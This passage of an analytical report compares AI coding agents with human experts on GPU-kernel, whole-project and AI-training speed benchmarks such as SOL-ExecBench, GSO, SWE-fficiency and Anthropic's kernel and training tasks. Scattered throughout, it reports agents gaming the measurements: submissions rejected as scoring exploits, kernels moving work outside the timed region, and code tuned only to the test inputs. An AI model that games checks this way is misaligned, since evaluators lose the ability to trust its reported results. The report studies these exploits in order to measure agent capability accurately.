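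On matrix multiplication, the AI kernels were generally 20 to 50 per cent slower than the compiled ones. On layer normalisation, which rescales numbers and spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, Makora's kernel ran 2.6 times as fast as the others on one data-centre GPU. For a matrix multiplication fused with a further operation, KernelLLM's kernel was fastest on one data-centre GPU and compiled kernels were fastest on another.

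The hand-written kernels came from public tutorials with minimal changes. Red Hat chose them because most engineers start there. That is reasonable for advising those engineers, but beating these kernels does not show that a tool can beat an expert. The AI tools were at a disadvantage against the two compilers, which tried many settings on each GPU, in Helion's case for hours, while the AI kernels got no such tuning. However, KernelLLM had human help, since people had to repair its code before it worked properly. The results date from February 2026 and cover two tools used in a particular way. Agents that time their own work have since done much better.

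For a company that already serves AI models, the relevant baseline is the kernels it now runs. Oliaro and colleagues used the kernels that ship with leading inference programs as their baseline, which is partly why their best average speedup across complete models was only 1.25x.

### SOL-ExecBench

All of these baselines go out of date as software improves, so Nvidia built a benchmark that measures kernels against the limits of the hardware. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, March 2026) contains 235 problems. SOL stands for "speed of light", engineers' slang for the fastest that a chip could run a program. An AI model extracted 7,400 pieces of code from 124 recent AI models, and the team narrowed them down to 94 single operations, 82 larger blocks, 33 problems with low-precision numbers and 26 taken from software for serving language models. Most problems come in about 16 input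 sizes. A fifth of the problems come from training and the rest from running a model. The benchmark times kernels on Nvidia's B200 GPU, with its clock fixed at 1,500 megahertz to reduce variation between runs.

A program called SOLAR calculates the limit for each problem:

T_limit = the larger of (operations / peak rate) and (bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

One problem is to multiply two matrices and add a third. This requires moving about 126 megabytes, which takes 0.016 milliseconds at the B200's 8 terabytes a second. The arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds at the peak rate. A perfect kernel would do both at once, so the shortest possible time is 0.06 milliseconds.

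The score compares a kernel's time with this limit and with a baseline:

S = (T_baseline − T_limit) / ((T_kernel − T_limit) + (T_baseline − T_limit))

Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5. The score rises to 0.67 at 75 microseconds, 0.83 at 60 and 1 at 50, and falls to 0.25 at 200. An incorrect kernel scores 0.

The formula is easier to read in terms of avoidable time, the gap between the baseline and the limit. If a kernel removes a fraction h of that gap, its score is 1 / (2 − h). A score of 0.56 means the kernel removed 21 per cent of the avoidable time, and a score of 0.82 means it removed 78 per cent.

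SOL-ExecBench measures speedups against baseline programs that Nvidia produced by having AI agents optimise the PyTorch program supplied with each problem. The agents worked in several rounds and could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, and Nvidia kept the fastest correct version of each program. Its checks rejected 14.5 per cent of the agents' submissions as scoring exploits, which are changes that raise the measured score without making the program faster at its real task. A speedup on the benchmark therefore compares one AI system with another, rather than with a human expert. Contestants can also write their own kernels in a lower-level language, which the baseline agents could not do. Nvidia has not released the baseline programs and may replace them with faster ones, which would lower the score of an unchanged kernel.

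### From 1.38x to 4.40x

At least five developers have tried their agents on most or all of the problems, and the table below gives the results for three. Cursor published its results in April 2026, in the post by Lin and colleagues. Edward Lin, who co-wrote the post, also led the benchmark project at Nvidia. doubleAI followed in May with *WarpSpeed approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (2026). *CompoundingKernel*, by Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), gives Amazon's results, the latest of the three, as of 11 November.

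| Developer | Date | Problems | Average speedup over the baseline | Share of problems faster than the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, with Nvidia | April 2026 | 235 | 1.38x | 63% |
| doubleAI | May 2026 | 235 | 2.24x | 90% |
| Amazon | November 2026 | 209 | 4.40x | 99% |

Cursor's agents worked for three weeks on 27 GPUs. They more than doubled the speed on 45 problems, but their median score was 0.56, so on a typical problem they removed only about a fifth of the avoidable time. Cursor thinks more GPUs would have helped, because hundreds of problems and agents shared the 27.

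doubleAI, a company that specialises in optimising software, let its system WarpSpeed search for one day. Its fastest low-precision kernel, for attention with 4-bit numbers, ran 14.9 times as fast as the baseline. The company contrasts its single day with Cursor's three weeks, though days of searching mean little without the number of GPUs and agents at work. It also found scoring exploits in some of Cursor's kernels, in which case the true average for April was somewhat below 1.38x.

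Amazon ran more than a thousand agents at once, all using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its kernels held first place on all three public leaderboards it entered, with mean scores of 0.82 for single operations, 0.82 for larger blocks and 0.91 for low-precision problems. The median speedup was 3.78x, so a few extreme results (the largest was 1,062x) don't account for the average. Amazon did not publish its results on the 26 problems from serving software. Including them, based on Amazon's own timing, gives about the same average speedup, 4.47x. On the low-precision problems the average was 9.19x. In May, Wang and colleagues had reported no correct kernels in 30 attempts at low-precision tasks, and called this kind of work completely unsolved. Amazon's results contradicted that about six months later, though on different tasks and with much stronger systems.

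On Amazon's own GPUs, the same kernels were 11.2 times as fast as the output of PyTorch's compiler. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference between this figure and 4.47x partly to their GPUs' higher clock speed than Nvidia's, which accounts for a factor of 1.19. The rest arises because the compiler's output is about 2.11 times slower than the benchmark's baseline. They treat 4.47x as the more meaningful result.

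The three systems in the table differed in their agent software and computing power as well as their AI models, so the table doesn't isolate how fast the models improved in seven months. METR's study had already shown how much those other differences can matter, and Amazon's own experiments support this. One compared an AI controller with a fixed rule for deciding which kernel the agents should work on next. The controller did better on 35 of 38 problems when each had 24 hours, but on only 15 when each had the same number of correct attempts. Its advantage came from making 2.4 times as many correct attempts in the 24 hours, not from making better choices than the rule.

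Extra attempts soon brought smaller gains, though. The first 2 per cent of the kernels that Amazon tested produced 81 per cent of the total gain in score. A company that wants faster kernels rather than a high leaderboard rank could probably get most of the benefit for a small part of the cost.

### Nvidia's matrix library

Tests on matrix multiplication compare AI with the best human work, which none of these averages does. Nvidia's specialists have tuned the company's matrix multiplication library, cuBLAS, for many years. Cursor's agents wrote a kernel from scratch that reached 86 per cent of cuBLAS's speed. The kernel was up to 9 per cent faster than cuBLAS when one of the matrices had few rows, as happens when a language model generates its answer.

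By August an agent had beaten cuBLAS in one narrow case. In *KernelArc*, Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026) at the Belgian research centre imec gave an agent eight hours to write a kernel that multiplies matrices with 4,096 rows and columns on an H100. The kernel reached 766 trillion operations a second, or 77 per cent of the chip's peak, and beat cuBLAS by 3.2 per cent. But the agent worked from a detailed human-written guide that laid out the optimisations in order, and the kernel only had to handle one matrix size. Kundu and colleagues describe the test as deliberately favourable and don't claim that the kernel is faster in general.

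Amazon's November results suggest that matrix multiplication was still hard to optimise. Its kernels were furthest from the hardware limit on plain matrix multiplications and on complete model layers. Two of its 209 kernels were slower than the baseline. One, which ran at 0.96x the baseline speed, performs a matrix multiplication followed by an addition. imec's agents had scored 0.546 on that problem, slightly better than the baseline, after a single agent had got stuck at 0.441. The other kernel ran at 0.30x, partly because a code review had rejected a version that relied on a library.

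This weakness matters more for effective compute than the averages do, because the large speedups come mostly from operations that no tuned library covers, and those operations take up the smaller part of a language model's running time. Qu and colleagues plan to put their kernels into a program for serving language models. They expect a smaller gain there because such programs already use tuned library kernels.

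### A contest between agents

Developers usually report the benchmark results for their own systems, but the FlashInfer AI Kernel Generation Contest at the MLSys conference in 2026 had outside judges. It drew 245 submissions from teams, who had to produce kernels for serving language models on Nvidia's latest generation of GPUs. The organisers ranked them on correctness and speed. The contest had two modes, one in which an AI agent made all the decisions and one in which a human could steer it.

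Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, describe how their University of Washington team took a first, a second and a third place without writing or editing any kernel code. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, wrote a correct version in Triton, translated it into CUDA, Nvidia's lower-level language, and then repeatedly measured and revised it. The team won first place in the mode without human steering. In the steered mode, most of the human input was a single sentence at a time, such as a suggestion to use the tensor cores.

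This is good evidence that people no longer need to write kernel code to get a competitive kernel. It is weaker evidence about how agents compare with experts, because the other teams also used AI agents, and a ranking doesn't measure the speedup over the kernels that companies now use. People also designed the procedure that the agents followed.

### Distance from the limit

How much faster a kernel could still become depends on how close its running time is to the hardware limit, which a speedup doesn't measure. Suppose two kernels each cut a running time from 120 microseconds to 40, a speedup of 3x. If the limit is 36 microseconds for the first and 4 for the second, the first can become at most 11 per cent faster, while the second could become ten times as fast. Their scores are 0.95 and 0.76 respectively.

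Nvidia's Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup over the original PyTorch program and its remaining distance to the hardware limit (0.10 on a logarithmic scale). Some kernels were ten times faster than PyTorch and still more than ten times slower than the hardware allowed. In Cursor's results, the attention kernel scored 0.97 and had almost nothing left to gain. A low-precision kernel for mixture-of-experts models was 1.39 times as fast as the baseline but scored only 0.58, which is the score the formula gives for that speedup when the limit is so far away that it hardly affects the result.

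The room for improvement also depends on the type of task. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes Nvidia's tool for calculating the limits, puts the average gap between eager PyTorch and the hardware limit at 4.3x for KernelBench's single operations, 21.6x for its sequences and 54.6x for its complete models. A 2x speedup is therefore considerable for a single operation but modest for a complete model.

Hardware limits also help to catch errors. A 1,000x speedup might be real if the baseline was very slow, and readers can't tell from the ratio alone. But if a kernel runs faster than the calculated hardware limit, either the timing or the limit is wrong, and Nvidia treats such results as a signal to investigate.

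Lin and colleagues validate the score by reporting a correlation of 0.98 with the fraction of avoidable time removed. But when both use the same baseline, one is an exact function of the other, so a high correlation was almost inevitable. More seriously, the score rises little with further speedups near the top of its range. According to Qu and colleagues, a perfect kernel would be about 10 times as fast as the baseline on single operations and about 38 times as fast on low-precision problems. Amazon's averages were 4.04x and 9.19x, which leaves room for a further 2.5x on single operations and about 4x on low-precision problems. Yet the low-precision kernels have the higher score, 0.91 against 0.82. Doubling their speed would halve the chip time they need but raise their score by only about 0.05. The kernel's running time divided by the hardware limit is therefore a better measure for estimating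 future compute gains, because it depends on neither the baseline nor the shape of the score's formula.

Even that ratio is only as reliable as the calculated hardware limit. A chip slows down when it reaches its power or temperature limit, so the calculated time may be unachievable in practice. The calculation also uses the number of operations in the original program and ignores the values in the data. A method that needs fewer operations, such as Strassen's algorithm for matrix multiplication, or one that takes advantage of repeated values, could in principle run faster than the calculated "speed of light".

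## Tests on whole software projects against expert patches

A kernel benchmark gives an agent one short program to speed up. Most slow software is part of a project with hundreds of files, and someone first has to find the slow part. To test agents on this, researchers search the public history of well-known projects for changes ("patches") that an expert made to speed up the code. They restore the project to its state before the patch, give an agent the code and usually a script that runs slowly, and ask it to make the script faster. Then they time the script with the agent's patch and with the expert's, and score the agent's speedup as a fraction of the expert's.

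Speeding up a whole project is harder than optimising a kernel because the agent has to work out which of thousands of functions causes the delay, and change it without breaking anything else. Projects in the SWE-Perf benchmark average 170,000 lines of code. In another benchmark, SWE-fficiency, an average of 54,000 of the project's own tests run the code that the expert changed.

The tasks are also closer to ordinary computing. Most come from free Python libraries such as NumPy and pandas, which scientists and companies use to process data on ordinary processors. A faster pandas does little for an AI laboratory whose chips mostly multiply matrices, so these tests are better evidence about computing in general than about AI training.

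### Three benchmarks from 2025

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) collects 102 tasks from ten projects. About 60 per cent of the tasks require changes in languages other than Python, such as C. An agent solves a task if its patch is correct and makes the code at least 95 per cent as fast as the expert's patch does. The best model in May 2025, Claude 4.0, solved fewer than 5 per cent of the tasks, and GPT-4o solved none. Giving two other models ten attempts at each task raised their scores only to about 15 per cent.

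*SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 140 tasks from nine projects and measures running time on the projects' own unit tests, which are short checks of correctness. The score is the average reduction in running time, counting only the statistically significant part of each reduction. The experts' patches scored 10.85 per cent, and the best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 2.26 per cent.

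Unit tests are a poor measure of speed because projects deliberately keep them short. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses separate slow workloads, written by hand, for its 498 tasks. Writing them took nearly 200 hours, according to OpenHands (2026), whose agent software all three benchmarks used. *SWE-fficiency* scores an agent by dividing its speedup by the expert's, so an agent that makes a script 1.2 times faster scores 0.24 if the expert made it 5 times faster. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average score, 0.225.

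| Benchmark | Tasks | Score | Early result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | Share of tasks with at least 95% of the expert's speed | Under 5% (Claude 4.0, May 2025) | 44.1% (Claude Opus 4.7, July 2026) |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | Average significant cut in running time (experts: 10.85%) | 2.26% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, July 2025) | No newer public result as of April 2026 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | Harmonic mean of the fraction of the expert's speedup | 0.225 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.348 (MiniMax M3, June 2026) |

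Scores on GSO have risen fast. GSO's developers reported in late 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25 per cent. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page now lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1 per cent, Opus 4.6 at 42.4 and GPT-5.5 at 40.2, but includes no later models. These figures probably include some scoring exploits counted as successes, since GSO has a separate "hack-adjusted" score that penalises them. LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page lists MiniMax M3, a model with downloadable weights, at 0.348.

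In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran the expert patches from SWE-Perf, SWE-fficiency and GSO three times on each of four kinds of cloud machine. In SWE-Perf, only 11 of 140 patches met the benchmark's own standard for a real speedup in all 12 runs, and the median patch changed the running time by 0.03 per cent. An agent can't fall far behind an expert whose patch does almost nothing, so SWE-Perf is weak evidence about the gap between agents and experts. In SWE-fficiency, 411 of 498 patches met that benchmark's standard in every run. In GSO only 39 of 102 did, but 91 were faster than the original code in every run, so the gains were usually real even where they fell below GSO's threshold.

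### Why 0.23 doesn't mean a quarter of the expert's speed

The SWE-fficiency score is easy to misread because a model's average can be far below its typical result. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.225, but its median score was 0.99, so it nearly matched the expert on a typical task. It beat the expert on 43 per cent of tasks, sped up the code by less than the expert did on 47 per cent, slowed it on 1 per cent and broke the project's tests on 9 per cent.

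The average is so much lower because it is a harmonic mean. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the scores on N tasks, the average is

N / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + …)

Ma and colleagues set a minimum of 0.001 for each score. An agent that matched the expert on 497 of the 498 tasks and scored 0.001 on the other would average 0.33. Scores this low occur because a patch that fails the tests counts as no change, and some experts' speedups were very large (up to 249,000x). Chen and colleagues calculate that the ten lowest-scoring tasks account for 58 to 83 per cent of the sum in the average's denominator, depending on the model. With a minimum of 0.5, Claude Opus 4.6's average would rise from 0.155 to 0.952.

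One reason to use the harmonic mean is that it gives the compute multiplier when workloads have equal shares of computing time. If a company's computing time with the experts' patches were divided equally among the 498 workloads, the company would need about 4.4 times as much computing time with Claude Opus 4.5's patches instead. But a workload that an expert made 1,000 times faster would have taken 1,000 times as much computing time before the patch, and few companies would have kept running it.

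The choice of average also affects comparisons between models. Opus 4.6 does better on GSO than the older Opus 4.5 and has a slightly higher median on SWE-fficiency, but its official SWE-fficiency score is lower. MiniMax M3's score of 0.348 may therefore reflect fewer very poor results rather than faster code on the typical task.

Agents look stronger still if users can choose among several attempts. Chen and colleagues examined ten public sets of results from different models on the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose expert patches had passed every rerun. On 384 of these tasks, or 85 per cent, at least one of the ten matched or beat the expert. On the other 66, the best patch typically reached 85 to 88 per cent of the expert's speedup. This measure is optimistic but not unrealistic, because a user can time ten patches and keep the fastest, though making sure that it is also correct takes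 more work.

### Where agents fell short

The earlier agents often changed the wrong code. In Ma and colleagues' tests, more than 68 per cent of the experts' gains came from functions that the agents never edited. The agents also stopped too soon. When they did worse than the expert, they had typically used 30 to 50 of the 100 actions allowed, and many stopped as soon as they found any measurable speedup.

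The agents also preferred shortcuts. In one pandas task, the expert avoided a slow conversion of the data and made the script 20.5 times faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a faster route for data with no missing values, which made the script 2.3 times faster. Other agents stored earlier results for reuse or wrote code that was fast only for inputs like those in the test script.

In 2025, agents had difficulty carrying out optimisations as well as finding the right place for them. Shetty and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini written descriptions of the experts' strategies, and it still solved only 5.7 per cent of GSO's tasks in one attempt. With ten attempts and no such help, it solved 21 per cent of the tasks that needed only Python and 4 per cent of the rest. By 2026 the remaining gap was narrower. On about half of the 66 tasks where no agent matched the expert, the best patch applied the expert's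 general strategy, but less thoroughly.

None of these scores measures whether an agent can decide what is worth optimising. Peng, Gupte and colleagues (2025), in *SysLLMatic*, object that SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency assume somebody has already identified the target. This criticism applies more to SWE-Perf, which names the functions to speed up, than to SWE-fficiency, which supplies a slow script and leaves the agent to find the cause. Their system measures where a program spends its time, then uses a language model to rewrite those parts. It made large Java applications 1.54 times faster on average, compared with 1.01 times for compiler optimisation. They did not compare those results with an expert's.

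### Planted slowdowns

Researchers can also make the slow code themselves. For *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) had an AI system adapt open-source C programs and add slowdowns to them, such as poor memory layout, missing vector instructions and bad compiler settings. The system made the tasks harder until a trial agent could solve only about 45 per cent of them. A separate AI solver wrote a fast version of each program, which the agents under test never saw. A human expert chose the final 12 tasks.

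When researchers plant a slowdown in a program, they know that a large gain is possible and what kind of fix it needs, whereas with a historical task they know only what one expert found. They can therefore test whether an agent diagnoses a particular fault. There is also no published patch that the agent could have memorised, although it may have memorised the original open-source program. But the baseline is deliberately bad code, so the size of the speedup is weak evidence of how much faster real software could become.

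In May 2026, seven combinations of a model and agent software achieved average speedups of 3.1x to 9.9x. GLM-5.1 had the highest average, but that average excludes two tasks on which it had no valid result. No other agent did better than 2.3x on those tasks, so excluding them raised its average. On the nine tasks that both completed with the same agent software, GPT-5.5 averaged 13.7x and GLM-5.1 averaged 9.8x. Claude Opus 4.7 made a text-processing program 23.5 times faster with one company's agent software but 1.04 times faster with another's. Luck may explain some large differences like this, because Cui and colleagues ran each combination only once per task.

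They also tried starting a new session from the finished code and a written summary of the first session. All eight trials produced further gains, from 2 to 148 per cent. These gains may be due to the extra computing time, but they show that the agents had stopped while improvements were still possible.

### Three scientific programs

In *Is Manual Software Optimization a Thing of the Past?*, Poličar, Špendl and Hočevar (2026) of the University of Ljubljana gave an agent, Claude Opus 5, much more time to work on three problems in scientific computing. They defined the task, the standard for a correct answer and a way of checking it. The agent then worked alone, in some cases for several hours. All reported times come from a MacBook Pro.

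The first problem was t-SNE, a method that draws large datasets as two-dimensional maps in which similar items lie close together. The agent had to speed up openTSNE, a mature program that its developers had already optimised heavily, without changing its accuracy or how people use it. It ran the project's 174 unit tests after every change and kept only changes that reduced the running time. Overnight it tried about 60 ideas and kept 34, including better memory layout, more parallel work and a mathematical simplification of one step. On 500,000 data points the main stage became 4.4 to 7.7 times faster, depending on the settings. With the slowest setting, its running time fell from 62 minutes to 8. This stage usually takes 80 to 90 per cent of the total time, so by Amdahl's law the whole program would run about 2.6 to 4.6 times faster.

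The agent wrote a new program for gene set enrichment analysis, which scores how active groups of genes are in a tissue sample. Its scores had to match those of existing software exactly. The program scored 2,000 groups in 1,000 samples in 2.2 seconds, a 136x speedup over GSEApy, the fastest existing program, which took 5 minutes. The agent started from a formula in another package, GSVA. In theory the formula needs much less computation, but GSVA's code did not take advantage of this.

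The most surprising result was in graphlet counting. Graphlets are small patterns of connected points in a network, and biologists count them to describe things such as how proteins interact. The standard program, Orca, uses a method from 2014 that avoids listing every pattern. The agent devised a new algorithm that counted the patterns in a human protein network in 13 seconds, about 160 times faster than Orca, which took 35 minutes. In tests on random networks, the new algorithm's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of connections, while Orca's grew with the cube. The counts had to match Orca's and those from brute-force enumeration exactly.

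Experts, including the original developers of openTSNE and Orca, reviewed the code and confirmed that it was correct. The study's authors include Poličar, who helped to write openTSNE, and Hočevar, who helped to write Orca, so they knew the old programs well and had little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses.

### Is manual optimisation over?

Poličar and colleagues argue that manual optimisation "may indeed be a thing of the past" for well-scoped problems with verifiable answers. This conflicts with the benchmark results much less than it seems to. On SWE-fficiency, the average score is low, but the median is close to the expert's level. The Ljubljana agent also used a newer model than any in the published GSO scores, and it could work overnight, while agents on GSO and SWE-fficiency had at most three hours per task.

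It also had unusually good checks. Existing programs could supply exact answers to two of the three problems, whereas most projects have only tests that may miss errors. Agents also benefit from feedback on speed. In *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), agents beat automatic tools for running code in parallel by up to 5.0x, but they did worse without scores for their attempts than with them.

The benchmarks contradict a broader version of the claim. Even Claude Opus 4.7 fell short on more than half of GSO's tasks in a single attempt. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) reran 30 performance fixes by agents that live projects had accepted, and only 18 delivered the promised gain (*Merged, Not Measured*). The Ljubljana study reports successes on three problems chosen by its researchers, which can't show how often an agent would succeed on the next one. Still, for a slow program with an exact correctness check,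 it now makes sense to let an agent try before paying a specialist. Humans in the Ljubljana study still chose the programs, defined correctness and reviewed the code, and the study doesn't report how many hours this took.

### What an expert patch is worth as a baseline

An expert patch is one person's work on one occasion and may be far from the best an expert could do. Engineers often stop once the code is fast enough, and they have to keep it readable for colleagues. The agent only has to make a given script faster without breaking the tests. In one SWE-fficiency task, GPT-5 mini, one of the weakest models, achieved a speedup of 1.98x, compared with the expert's 1.38x. In a GSO task, o4-mini found a way to count the images in a file without decompressing each one, while the human developer had only added a simple check. These results show that the code could be made faster than the expert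 made it, but not that the model is the better engineer.

Other features of the design favour the expert. The researchers keep only tasks on which the expert succeeded, and they write the slow script to demonstrate the expert's improvement. An agent that speeds up a different part of the library gets no credit unless the script uses that part.

The expert's patch may also be in the model's training data, since it comes from a popular public project. Epoch AI notes that OpenHands lets models browse the web, so an agent could also look up the patch if the testers left that option on. Shetty and colleagues argued in 2025 that scores under 5 per cent made contamination unlikely, but this argument no longer applies now that scores exceed 40 per cent. They also argued that a model which clearly beats the expert must be doing more than remembering. That is true of the tasks where a model does so,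 but a copied patch would still pass GSO's 95 per cent threshold.

There is some evidence against widespread copying. Agents that remembered the patches would presumably have edited the same functions as the experts, and the agents in Ma and colleagues' tests often edited different ones. But this evidence comes mainly from older models and from tasks where they did badly. A better test would compare a model's scores on patches published before and after its training cutoff.

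Even if no model copied anything, an agent that matches an expert's patch frees no computing power, because users of NumPy and pandas already have those patches. A score of 100 per cent on GSO would show that agents can do this kind of work, but the compute gains would have to come from speeding up the current versions. The Ljubljana agent sped up the current version of openTSNE, and its graphlet algorithm was new, so it could not have copied either result from an existing patch.

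## Tests on AI training tasks against expert hours

A project's public history records an expert's patch, but rarely how long the expert worked on it. Some tests therefore measure AI models against expert working time. The testers estimate how much faster a skilled person could make a program in an hour, a day or a week, then compare a model's result with those estimates. Suppose an expert needs eight hours to make a program 200 times faster and 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. A model that makes it 250 times faster has done the equivalent of between eight and 40 hours of expert work, regardless of how long the model took.

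### Anthropic's kernel and training tasks

Anthropic has published scores of this kind for its Claude models on two speed tests. In the kernel task, the model has to speed up one slow kernel. In the training task, it receives a program that trains a small language model using only CPUs, and has to make the program as fast as possible while it still passes the same correctness tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 equates a 4x speedup on the kernel task with about one hour of expert work, and a 200x speedup with about eight hours. By April 2026 Anthropic had added a third reference point, 300x for 40 hours. The training task has only one, 4x for four to eight hours, which comes from an expert's reference solution. All these times are Anthropic's own estimates.

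The table combines scores from that card, Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are two versions of one model.

| Model | Kernel task, best speedup | Training task, average speedup reported before June 2026 | Training task, average speedup in June 2026 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | – | 3.0x | 4.0x |
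| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 5.5x | 6.6x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 252x | 16.5x | 16.5x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190x | 34x | 30.8x |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 399x | 51.9x | 60.8x |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 372x | 34.8x | 50.7x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 32.6x |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 431x | – | 69.6x |

The kernel scores are each model's best attempt, so they partly reflect luck. The training scores are averages, over about 30 attempts per model in the re-run. (Anthropic excluded attempts that cheated, such as one that moved the work outside the timed part of the program.)

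Anthropic repeated the training test because the earlier runs had used machines with different types of processor, which affected the measured speedup. The re-run used one type for all ten models. The change matters most when comparing neighbouring models. Mythos 5's 69.6x is 34 per cent above the 51.9x that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview in April, but only 14 per cent above Mythos Preview's score on the same processors. The June card also lists Mythos Preview's earlier score as 42.4x, not 51.9x. The long-term trend is similar in both sets of results. From Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, the average speedup grew 17-fold in the original results and 15-fold in the re-run.

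### How much of the speedup comes from slow starting code

The kernel marks show how an expert's returns diminish. After one hour the kernel is 4 times as fast as at the start. The next seven hours multiply its speed by another 50, and a further 32 hours by only 1.5. Each doubling of the expert's time multiplies the speed by about 3.7 between the first and eighth hours, and by about 1.2 after that.

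Most of the 399x speedup therefore comes from the slow starting code, which an expert could have made 200 times faster in a day. Mythos Preview's best kernel is twice as fast as what an expert could produce in a day and 1.33 times as fast as what an expert could produce in a week. Mythos 5's best kernel is 1.44 times as fast as the expert's week of work. The week-based ratios are more relevant to a company whose kernels have already had a week of expert attention. They are still impressive, though they compare a model's best attempt with an estimate of what one expert could do.

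Hardware utilisation can't exceed 100 per cent, so if the new kernel does the same arithmetic as the old one, a 431x speedup means the old one ran at no more than 0.23 per cent of the hardware's peak rate. That is slightly below the rate of the single-core C program in Chen's series. By the same reasoning, the starting code in the training task, which was sped up 70x, ran at 1.4 per cent or less. Large training runs with published figures mostly reach 20 to 50 per cent, so a 70x speedup can't carry over to them.

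In a footnote to *When AI builds itself*, an essay on the automation of AI research, Anthropic writes that the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved and "should not be read as a real-world training speedup". Anthropic considers it more informative to compare models on the same task, or to compare a model with a skilled human.

The human scale for the training task stops at four to eight hours of work, which limits the comparison with experts. Mythos Preview's speedup was 13 times the expert's, but this doesn't mean it did 13 times as many hours of work. On the kernel task, an expert's speedup grew 50-fold between the first hour and the eighth. Nobody has published what speedup an expert could reach in a week on the training task, and it might be 10x or 60x. The essay says Claude went from "super helpful to superhuman" at this kind of work in under a year. On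 the training task, "superhuman" is justified only relative to an expert with one working day. The kernel task supports a stronger claim, because several models have passed the 40-hour mark.

### The same model with different software

In Anthropic's tests on the kernel task, Opus 4.6 reached a best speedup of 190x with the standard agent software and 427x with an experimental version. On the human scale, 190x corresponds to slightly less than a day's work and 427x to more than a week's. The 427x is also higher than the score of a newer model, Mythos Preview, with standard software, and almost equal to that of Mythos 5, another newer model.

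Results also depend on how long a model keeps optimising. Opus 4.8 averaged 32.6x on the training task, well below the 50.7x its predecessor Opus 4.7 averaged. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up optimisation, treating the result as good enough, although its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. A user could perhaps recover much of the difference by telling it to continue, just as second sessions produced further gains in PERFOPT-Bench. The better attempts are probably more relevant than the average for forecasting what AI agents can add to effective compute, since users can run several attempts and keep the best.

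### Why the tests no longer separate the models

Both tasks belong to a suite that Anthropic designed to rule out a dangerous capability, automating AI research. A model that failed these simple research tasks clearly couldn't do a researcher's job. Opus 4.5 passed the thresholds on most of the tasks in November 2025. Mythos 5 passes all but one, which is to write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. Its compiler handled 85.3 per cent of the complex test programs, below the threshold of 90 per cent, which corresponds to about 40 hours of expert work.

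Passing the suite doesn't show that a model can do a researcher's job, because each task is short and has a well-defined goal. Anthropic now relies mainly on its staff's experience with the models, and in June it judged that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its researchers. METR tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities either. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described measurement as a growing problem for public models too.

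The human-hour scale has lost most of its use for the same reason. On the kernel task, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 are all rated only as "more than 40 hours". Anthropic could add a mark at 400 hours, but someone would have to estimate what an expert could do in ten weeks, and judging by the existing kernel marks, the extra speedup would probably be small.

### TasteVal and the use of experimental compute

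Finding a better way to train a model usually takes many experiments, each of which uses computing time. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models choose those experiments. They tested 20 models on eight research problems, which they keep secret so that no model can learn the answers in training. In a similar problem that they published but did not use in the test, the researcher gets about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and has to select 500 million on which to train a small language model. The training program is fixed apart from a few settings, and the score depends on how well the trained model predicts unseen text.

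The model under test only designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use one H100 GPU for up to 40 hours within a 120-hour period.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. The experts worked with the same coding agent and limits, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. Each problem received three expert attempts on average, and the best one is the baseline.

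The score is a ratio of computing times:

multiplier = (GPU-hours the expert needed to reach a score) / (GPU-hours the model needed to reach the same score)

The expert and the model seldom end with the same score, so the comparison uses the time each took to reach the lower of their two final scores. If the expert's best result took the full 40 hours and the model passed it after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model finishes with a lower score than the expert, the multiplier is below 1.

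Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3x, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.7x and Opus 4.8 scored 0.84x. The margins of error are wide because there are few problems and the multipliers vary greatly between them. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15x to 4.37x, so it probably beat the experts, but the exact figure is unreliable. The intervals for Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 both include 1. The Opus 5.5 figure is also indirect, since Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and converted the result into expert units.

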